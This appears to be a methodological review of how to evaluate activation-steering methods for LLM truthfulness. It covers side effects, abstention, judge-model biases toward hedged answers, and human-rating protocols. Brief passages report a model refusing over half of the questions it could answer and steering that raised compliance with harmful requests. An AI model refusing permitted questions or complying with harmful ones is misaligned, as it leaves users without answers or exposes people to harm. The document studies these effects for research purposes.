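The same steering strength can cause a small shift with one method and a large one with another, so comparing methods at equal strength isn't fair. Kaneko and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence instead. They used 491 TruthfulQA questions to compute the vectors, 163 to set the strengths and 163 for the final test. To set the strengths, they ran each method at several strengths, measured the KL divergence, and interpolated to find the strengths that gave 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token. They chose 0.05 as the main budget before looking at test scores, and the methods ranked the same at the other two budgets.

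Steering methods with equal KL divergence can differ in how useful their changes are, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge. One method might mostly shift the words that determine the answer, while another shifts punctuation and tone. Kaneko and colleagues measured the divergence on text from the task, so a study of side effects should add a comparison on ordinary text. Their methods rebuild the activations even at zero strength, which changes the output before any steering. Studies of such methods should also report the divergence from the original model.

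The alternative is to plot truthfulness against ability over the whole range of steering strengths. A method is clearly better if it gives more truthfulness at every level of ability. *Steer2Edit* (2026) makes this comparison on two models, measuring ability with tests of arithmetic, code and common sense, and reports that its method beats three others. It measures truthfulness by whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one, so the curve can't show whether the model is still willing to answer.

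Both comparisons are unfair if researchers choose the steering strength on the test set, because that favours methods with more settings to try. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method on their evaluation prompts for some analyses, and they note that this may make the results optimistic.

### Broad tests of side effects

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each test aimed to make the answer express one of 500 concepts, such as a topic. They did not steer for truthfulness, and used TruthfulQA only as one of eleven measures of side effects, alongside MMLU and measures of mathematics, social bias and refusals.

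No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt without also causing larger average side effects. This held for over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and for 89–92% when the weight fell mostly on a few of them. These are some of the results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2, in English and then averaged over four other languages:

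| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR, a learned intervention at all layers | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The last row matters most here, because many truthfulness vectors are differences of means. The vector was about as effective in other languages as in English, but it did more than twice the damage. Checking fluency only on prompts like the training data could therefore underestimate the harm. The loss of relevance may be less of a concern for truthfulness, because a true answer can stay on the question, whereas an answer that has to include an unrelated concept tends to drift from it.

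Some weak interventions improved other abilities. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains on MMLU, so the gains did not come only from disturbing the model. A vector can therefore slightly raise a benchmark score even if it wasn't built to do so.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models against hallucination using five methods. For invented facts, steering had little effect on Gemma-2-2B or Qwen-2.5-7B, but two methods improved Llama-3.1-8B's score by 50% over its baseline. The score is the share of prompts without a hallucination, so the improvement may have come from more correct answers, more declined questions, or both.

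Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement in the target behaviour by its side effects on other behaviours. For hallucination in Gemma, four of the five ratios were negative. Hallucination itself must have got worse in those four cases, because the measure of side effects is a root mean square, which can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead interpret a negative ratio to mean that side effects grew more than the target improved. Their measure also counts improvements in other behaviours as side effects, so a high value doesn't always mean harm.

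Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, so a study that tested only reasoning would have missed much larger changes in other behaviours. Steering the models away from answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting, Llama also complied more often with harmful requests and gave more openly biased answers.

Siu and colleagues normally discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on everyday instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They describe the filter as removing vectors with a divergence below 0.1, which is probably a mistake, because that would keep the most disruptive ones.

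### Studies that report small losses

Some studies find that truthfulness improves with little loss elsewhere. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* concludes that its gains come without substantial loss of general ability. The gains it reports are its best results for each model. Dividing the true × informative score by the truth score gives the approximate share of answers that are informative.

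| Measure (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| True × informative | 38.5 → 42.7 | 34.9 → 39.1 |
| True | 70.0 → 67.5 | 45.0 → 57.5 |
| Informative, by division | 55 → 63 | 78 → 68 |
| Shortened MMLU | 53.4 → 49.7 | 64.2 → 65.7 |

The two products rose by similar amounts for opposite reasons. Gemma's answers became more informative but slightly less often true, while Llama's became more often true but less informative. Gemma lost 3.7 points on the shortened MMLU and Llama lost 2.3 on a test of common sense, but the other ability scores changed by less than two points.

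The truthfulness gains are less certain than they might seem from the small losses. The truth scores are consistent with a test of about 40 questions, where a product near 40% has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The paper also reports the best result from eleven steering strengths and doesn't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the strength.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives a stronger reason to think that abstention is avoidable. Its method raised the true × informative score on Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative. The paper leaves out separate measures of text quality because nonsense would score poorly for informativeness. That is reasonable for TruthfulQA answers, but the informativeness score doesn't measure damage to other tasks.

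### Counting correct, wrong and unanswered questions

In the invented results below, a model answers 1,000 factual questions with and without steering. Each row shows what happened to one group of unsteered answers under steering.

| Before steering | Correct after | Wrong after | Unanswered after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 380 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 | 400 |
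| Unanswered | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total after | 420 | 180 | 400 | 1,000 |

Steering raises accuracy among attempted questions from 56% (500 of 900) to 70% (420 of 600), although the model gives 80 fewer correct answers. If unanswered questions count as truthful, the truth score rises even more, from 60% to 82%. The table also shows that steering corrects only 40 wrong answers and loses 120 correct ones.

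A report should state separately how many wrong answers became correct, because the number can be zero. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models at six strengths each along the direction found by a hallucination probe, and no hallucinated answer became correct. The result may not extend to stronger methods, since the study intervened at a single layer and position, and six of the seven models had no instruction training.

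Even without steering, a model's accuracy on the questions it attempts can be much higher than the share of all questions it answers correctly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) excludes abstentions from the accuracy figure and records unreadable outputs separately. Both steps are useful if the study also reports the share of questions answered. Unreadable outputs are more likely to result from damage to the model than from caution, so counting them as abstentions would hide the cause.

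### Abstention caused by truthfulness vectors

In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen applied Inference-Time Intervention to Gemma 3 4B and gained 6.3 points on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the steered model hedged and abstained instead of giving wrong answers. Steering only the first three tokens of the answer kept 90% of the multiple-choice gain and reduced the hedging, but accuracy stayed low. This is a personal blog post that gives no counts for SimpleQA, so it is a reason to test for the effect but doesn't establish its size.

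Research papers report the same tendency on TruthfulQA. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), answers from LLaMA2-7B-Chat became less informative as the number of steered heads and the steering strength increased. The paper attributes this to the model encoding more truthfulness and so favoring answers that are true but uninformative. A vector that only encouraged caution would produce the same curve. Counting correct answers at each strength would help separate these explanations, because caution alone shouldn't increase the number of correct answers.

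Wang and colleagues found more uninformative answers under Inference-Time Intervention, and they attribute such failures to using one direction for every input. Their method chooses among several directions based on the model's current activations. It scored 9.9% higher on true × informative, on average, than the best method with a fixed direction, which suggests that some of the abstention comes from how researchers apply the vector.

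A vector can also produce refusals directly. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed a direction from cases where models refused for lack of knowledge. Adding it generally made them refuse more of the prompts they would otherwise have answered, with the largest effect in a Llama model and a smaller one in Gemma. Such a vector would be a good control for truthfulness steering. If it gives the same truth score as the truthfulness vector at the same rate of abstention, reduced willingness to answer is enough to explain the gain.

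### When more abstention is a gain

Declining a question is an improvement if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. But a model that evades a question under pressure may be able to answer it correctly. To tell whether a model declines the questions it can't answer correctly, researchers need to find out what it would have answered.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, without steering, on logic problems to label true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect, so the meaning of the option was not the main cause.

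When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the abstention is a bias rather than an inability. That is only partly convincing, because guessing would give 50%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about a third of the answers. The models also scored lower on these questions than on the full set (79.4%), so abstention depended partly on difficulty.

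Whether the extra option helped depends on the cost of a wrong answer:

| | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Accuracy on attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "Unknown" | 79.4 | 20.6 | – | 79 |
| With "Unknown" | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 91 |
| Declining 34.5% at random | 52.0 | 13.5 | 34.5 | 79 |

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. The extra option then raises the total score if c is above about 1.4. A penalty that high may suit medical advice but not a trivia game. In the invented steering example, the threshold is only about 0.4, so steering would be worthwhile for many uses even though it lost 80 correct answers. Saying that the steered model knows or states more truths would still be misleading.

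A steering study can do the equivalent of removing the option by switching steering off on the questions the steered model declined. In the invented example, the unsteered model got 100 of the 300 newly declined questions right (33%), compared with 56% of all the questions it attempted. Some of those 100 will have been lucky guesses, so a better test is whether the model consistently gives the same answer when asked neutrally.

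Even if a steered model abstains mainly on questions it can't answer correctly, steering may not be necessary to achieve this. Researchers can have the unsteered model decline the same number of questions as the steered model, choosing those where it gives its own answer the lowest probability, with the cut-off set on separate data. If this leaves more correct answers than steering does, and no more wrong ones, the truthfulness vector is a poor way to make the model abstain.

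## Grading free-form answers with human verification

Answers are easy to sort into correct, wrong and unanswered when the model picks from a list. When it writes its own, a person or a judge model has to grade them for truth, and grading mistakes can look like an effect of steering. Free-form answers are still worth testing because they are how people mostly use language models, and a gain on multiple choice doesn't guarantee a gain on free-form answers.

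### Why a multiple-choice gain may not carry over

A multiple-choice score depends only on the listed answers. Suppose a model is asked about a goldfish's memory and gives the listed true answer a probability of 1% and the listed false answer 2%. Left to write its own answer, it would write "Three seconds", an unlisted answer with a probability of 40%. If steering raises the true answer to 3% and barely changes the other probabilities, the model gains a point on multiple choice but still writes "Three seconds".

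Steering also has more chances to do damage when the model writes an answer than when an evaluator scores one that somebody else wrote. Each steered word becomes part of the text the model continues from, so small shifts can build up. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *REAL* that Inference-Time Intervention often made free-form answers unstable, with unsupported claims and speculation. They were promoting a competing way of choosing attention heads, so their examples may not be typical.

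Multiple-choice and written answers can disagree even without steering. Chandak and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems in several ways and measured how well each grade agreed with whether the model's written answer was correct. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was only 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for a format scored like MC1, by the probability of each option. The gap is probably smaller for one-sentence facts than for mathematics, where a model that writes freely can work through the problem first.

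*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of a steering effect that disappeared in free-form answers. The steering vector was meant to make Llama 2 7B more corrigible (willing to accept changes to itself), not more truthful. The system prompt told the model never to let users change it, and the user asked it to make its tone more formal. Given two lettered options, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change." Without them, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. The example is one question with one sampled answer per format, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

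In the same paper, Pres and colleagues also report a more encouraging result for truthfulness. They took 50 open-ended prompts with truthful and hallucinated continuations and measured the probability Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to each continuation. Inference-Time Intervention made the truthful continuations more probable and the hallucinated ones less probable. But GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the two kinds may also have differed in style, and the model still wasn't writing its own answers.

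Another of their examples is a reason to sample several answers per question. They steered a model towards short-term choices and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering changed the next-word probabilities a lot, leaving "immediate" and "latter", the word that led to waiting, at 0.39 each. The model's answer was to wait, which made steering seem to have failed, but another sample could easily have gone the other way.

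### Steering Gemini with a trained vector

The most informative comparison of the two formats comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who also found the shortcuts in TruthfulQA's option lists, reported trying to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful with a steering vector. They trained the vector with BiDPO instead of averaging activation differences. BiDPO adjusts the vector step by step so that adding it makes the correct option more probable relative to an incorrect one, and subtracting it does the reverse. They used 256 TruthfulQA questions for training and another 256 for validation.

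The first results looked very good, but most of them did not survive an update of the model:

| | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, multiple choice | Gain of 16 points | 75% → 92.6% |
| 256 solved examples in the prompt | 74.6% → 78.8% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Gain of 17.8 points | At least 95% |
| Steered free answers | Won 56.6% of comparisons | Slightly worse than unsteered |

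For the free answers, the model received TruthfulQA questions without the options. On the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the steered answer from the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash over the unsteered one 56.6% of the time. If this test used the 256 validation questions, as its z-score of 2.1 suggests, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 63%. The judge picked the better answer rather than marking each one true or false, so the steered answers may have won partly on style.

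On the second version, steering raised the multiple-choice score by 17.6 points, but free-form answers got slightly worse. Turner and Kurzeja confirmed this by rating every pair of answers by hand without knowing which one was steered. They don't report how much worse the answers got, so the result is better evidence that the gain didn't carry over to free-form answers than that steering did harm. The unsteered model may also have already been fairly truthful in free-form answers, leaving little room to improve.

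On the first version, the vector also seemed to work on another benchmark, HaluEval, where one score rose from 25% to 56%. Turner and Kurzeja later discovered that their copy of the data had the correct answer reversed for every question. If each question had two possible answers, the score actually fell from 75% to 44%. The unsteered score of 25% was a sign of the error, since guessing would have given about 50%.

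They concluded that the vector might have taught the model to look for simple patterns in TruthfulQA. One of their results supports this. A single training step on one question raised the first version's TruthfulQA score by 10.5 points, while its Natural Questions score fell by 0.7. One question can't teach a model the facts needed to answer hundreds of others, so the step must have strengthened an ability the model already had. If that ability had been recognising true answers in general, the Natural Questions score should have risen too.

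Turner and Kurzeja call the result largely negative and ended the project because prompting worked better. The lessons they list include inspecting datasets by hand and testing longer answers sooner.

### The judge models behind TruthfulQA scores

The first judge model for TruthfulQA was GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to label answers true or false. They trained it on 6,900 reference answers from the benchmark and about 15,500 model answers that people had graded. They trained a second model the same way to grade informativeness.

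To test GPT-judge on unfamiliar models, they trained it without one family of models and compared its labels with human labels on that family. Its accuracy was often 90–96%, but it depended on the kind of answer. These are results for the largest GPT-3 with four prompts:

| Prompt | True according to people (%) | True according to GPT-judge (%) | GPT-judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default question and answer | 20.4 | 20.6 | 96.2 |
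| "Helpful", which asks for certainty | 58.1 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 49.1 | 88.7 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 40.5 | 79.8 |

According to the human graders, switching from the default prompt to the blog-post prompt raised truthfulness by 15.3 points. GPT-judge measured a gain of 19.9 points, so almost a quarter of that gain was grading error. Estimating roughly from the table, GPT-judge rated about 2.5% of the false answers as truthful under the default prompt and about 19% under the blog-post prompt. The blog-post answers were both longer and more conversational, and this comparison can't separate the effects of length and style.

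By February 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn the model that GPT-judge ran on. The research institute AllenAI trained two replacements on Llama 2 7B, one for truth and one for informativeness. The truth judge receives the question and the answer, with no reference answer, and completes the word "True:" with yes or no. According to its documentation, it is meant only for TruthfulQA and may fail on new questions, so it is unsuitable for a crossed set or a held-out set that researchers have written themselves.

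Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still used this judge in *UniSteer* to grade answers from Llama and Qwen models whose activations they edited with a generative model, and they reported true × informative. Such a score is easy to compare with earlier work that used the same judge, but each study still has to check whether the judge makes the same mistakes on answers steered by its own method as on unsteered answers.

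Li and colleagues checked this for Inference-Time Intervention by grading LLaMA-7B's answers by hand, without knowing which ones came from the steered model. GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but it didn't seem biased towards either condition. They attribute this to the small change in style.

This is good evidence for LLaMA-7B, but the headline gains came from other models. The KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was 0.27 for LLaMA-7B in one set-up and 0.40 in another, compared with 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Steering changed Alpaca's and Vicuna's predictions more, so it could also have changed their style more. A check on LLaMA-7B can't rule out a grading error for those two models.

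### How judges treat length and hedging

Lin and colleagues found that their judges did poorly on long answers. The informativeness judge was strongly biased towards calling them informative. On the blog-post answers it was right 86.2% of the time, slightly less than the 87.0% it would have scored by calling every answer informative. The truth judge tended to misclassify answers that were qualified, indirect or full of detail. For example, it marked as false a true answer that the result of swallowing powdered glass "depends on the size of the glass particles".

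Stronger evidence on hedging comes from *EMBER*, a benchmark presented in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It contains 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, but") or of confidence ("I am confident that") without changing the claims, and people then checked the wording. Judge models received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer. These results are for the answers that GPT-4 had originally written:

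| Judge | Wording | Correct answers passed (%) | Incorrect answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Doubtful | 47.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Plain | 94.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | Doubtful | 91.8 | 23.8 |

Both judge models were stricter when an answer expressed doubt, and the effect was much larger for the smaller one, Llama-3-8B. About 84% of these answers were correct. Llama-3-8B's grades would have put accuracy at 88% for the plain versions and 42% for the doubtful ones, which made the same claims. Phrases of confidence also made Llama-3-8B stricter, though far less. Human judges in the same study graded by correctness and showed no such bias.

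A steering vector that adds hedging would therefore look harmful when graded by a judge like Llama-3-8B. Hedging could hide a real gain or create a false one. It could also affect comparisons between two answers, like the one in the Gemini study. In a test of paired answers, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model's answers.

Judges can be too lenient as well. When Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini grade exam answers without a reference answer, over 80% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct. A judge trained on TruthfulQA's labels, which count non-committal answers as true, could also learn to treat doubt as a sign of truth. The direction of the bias depends on the judge, its instructions and the kind of hedge, so a study has to measure it.

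### How a judge can create a gain

In this invented example, half of a model's 1,000 answers are false, with and without steering. The judge passes every true answer, 30% of the hedged false answers and 10% of the unhedged ones. Steering raises the share of false answers that are hedged from 20% to 70%.

| Answers | Number before | Passed before | Number after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
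| True | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| False and hedged | 100 | 30 | 350 | 105 |
| False and plain | 400 | 40 | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 570 | 1,000 | 620 |

Measured truthfulness rises from 57% to 62%, but the model makes as many false claims as before. The judge's overall accuracy is 93% before steering and 88% after. Both figures seem acceptable, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can reliably compare two conditions.

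### Matching answers to a reference

Judging is easier when the grader has the correct answer. In answer matching, a grader model receives the question, a reference answer and the tested model's free-form answer, and decides only whether the two answers mean the same thing. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3's agreement with the true result was π = 0.72 when it judged correctness without a reference and π = 0.98 when it matched answers to one. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

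Chandak and colleagues also hand-graded 800 answers on each of two exam benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Using them cost no more than using multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to discuss.

The method needs questions with one specific correct answer. Many exam questions have one only when their options are shown, and removing the unsuitable questions cut the datasets by more than half. For a steering study, the held-out facts from earlier fit well because questions like "Which country is Riga in?" have one answer. TruthfulQA fits less well because a true answer about smashing a mirror could be that it shatters, that nothing special happens, or that you may cut yourself.

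A larger set of reference answers helps with grading free-form answers. When Lin and colleagues graded answers by hand, about 80% closely matched one of TruthfulQA's true or false reference answers. A matching program could compare each answer with both lists and send those that match neither or both to human raters. This is safer than counting every answer that doesn't match a true reference as false, which would penalize unusual true answers.

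A judge can wrongly reject hedged answers even when it has a reference answer. The judges in *EMBER* had reference answers, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, still rejected half of the correct answers that expressed doubt. Chandak and colleagues did not test vague answers or answers that name several possibilities, both of which steering might produce. The matcher's instructions should cover hedged, vague and multiple answers. For example, the matcher could ignore "I think" and put "It could be Latvia or Estonia" in a separate category.

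### A protocol for human rating

Lin and colleagues had raters judge TruthfulQA answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. For each answer, the raters chose one of 13 descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "contradiction", each with a truth score that the researchers had fixed in advance. For a steering study, the main weakness is that some descriptions mix how true an answer is with how firmly it is stated. A "qualified truth" scores lower than a plain one, so a change in hedging alone can change the score.

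The procedure below keeps the blinding and the fixed categories but marks truth, commitment and informativeness separately.

1. Generate all answers before rating any. Use the same questions and sampling settings in both conditions, and include the control interventions if possible.
2. Remove everything that identifies the condition and shuffle the answers. Give the two answers to a question to different raters, or keep them far apart in the queue.
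3. Have someone who won't rate truth rewrite each answer as a list of plain claims. "I'm not sure, but I think it's about three seconds" becomes "A goldfish's memory lasts about three seconds." Keep any word that changes the claim itself, such as "sometimes" or "some people believe".
4. Give only the question and these claims to the truth raters. They mark each claim true, false or impossible to settle, and record a source. The claim that answers the question decides the main mark, and false side claims count separately.
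5. Give the original answers to other raters, who mark commitment as plain, hedged or none, and informativeness as full, partial or none.
6. Use two raters for every mark, working independently, and a third to settle disagreements. Report their agreement before the third rater steps in, separately for each condition and style.
7. At the end, ask the raters of the original answers to guess which ones came from the steered model. If they guess much better than chance, steering has changed the style visibly and the blinding was incomplete for them.

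Step 3 matters most because it keeps an answer's style from influencing its truth grade. A language model can draft the claims, but a person should check a sample from each condition. If the model omitted claims more often from long or hedged answers, style would affect the grades again.

Here is how the marks would look for some possible answers to the question about a goldfish's memory:

| Answer | Truth | Commitment | Informativeness |
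|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts for months. | True | Plain | Full |
| It probably lasts for months. | True | Hedged | Full |
| I'm not sure, but I think it's about three seconds. | False | Hedged | Full |
| Scientists have studied goldfish memory. | True | Plain | None |
| I have no comment. | No claim | None | None |

A study can then report how many answers fall into each combination. In the invented example with the lenient judge, there would be 500 false answers in each condition, while hedged answers would rise from 100 to 350. The spurious gain would disappear, and the change in style would be visible.

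Raters can agree often by chance. If 90% of the claims are true, two raters who each mark 90% as true at random will agree 82% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this, so the report should include it with the raw agreement percentage. Lin and colleagues estimate that even people who had read their instructions would dispute the grading of 2–6% of TruthfulQA questions, and they warn that very small differences between models could come from grading.

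Grading every answer by hand is often practical. TruthfulQA's 817 questions produce 1,634 answers across two conditions. At two minutes per answer, grading them all once takes about 54 hours. Judge models are more useful for choosing among many steering strengths or grading thousands of answers.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

When there are too many answers to rate by hand, human labels on a sample can correct the judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical testing:

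$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p̂ is the share of answers the judge passes, q₁ is the share of true answers it passes, and q₀ is the share of false answers it fails. The result, θ̂, estimates the share of answers that are true. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning q₀ + q₁ is above 1.

It also shows that gains look smaller when the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge fails 10% of true answers and passes 30% of false ones, then q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.6, and a real gain of 10 points appears as 6. A gain can appear where there is none only if the error rates change between conditions, as they do when steering changes style.

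For this reason the human labels must come from both conditions. In the invented example q₁ is 1, and q₀ falls from 0.86 before steering to 0.76 after it. The corrected scores depend on which error rates the researcher uses:

| Source of the error rates | Before (%) | After (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.0 | 62.0 | 5.0 |
| Unsteered answers only | 50.0 | 55.8 | 5.8 |
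| Both conditions pooled | 46.9 | 53.1 | 6.2 |
| Each condition separately | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Correcting with the wrong error rates is worse than not correcting, because the formula divides by a number below 1, which enlarges the false gain. A single figure for how often a judge agrees with people, such as the one for MASK's automated labels, can't prevent this.

Researchers should also sample answers of each style for human labeling. Hedged false answers may be rare before steering, so a random sample could contain too few of them to estimate how often the judge passes them. Researchers can label, say, 100 hedged and 100 plain answers in each condition, then weight the results by how common each style is in that condition. Comparing results within each style also helps show whether a change in the judge's error rate comes from hedging or from another effect of steering.

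The correction adds its own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a case where about 200 labels bring the confidence interval below 10 points. But in that case the judge passes only as many answers as it would if all were false, so the estimate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. In the invented example, labelling 100 true and 100 false answers in each condition would leave an interval of about ±7 points around the corrected gain, even with unlimited judged answers. Halving that interval would take about 400 labelled false answers per condition, nearly as many as TruthfulQA would produce in the example.

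The method assumes that the human labels are correct. If they aren't, the estimated error rates measure how often the judge disagrees with the raters rather than how often it is wrong, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. The paper gives a further correction for raters whose error rates are known, but it requires the raters and the judge to make mistakes independently. Hedging could break this independence if the same cautious wording misled both the raters and the judge. Researchers can measure the raters' error rates by adding answers whose truth they have already established to the rating queue. These answers can come from a crossed set, which includes true and false answers, each with and without hedging.
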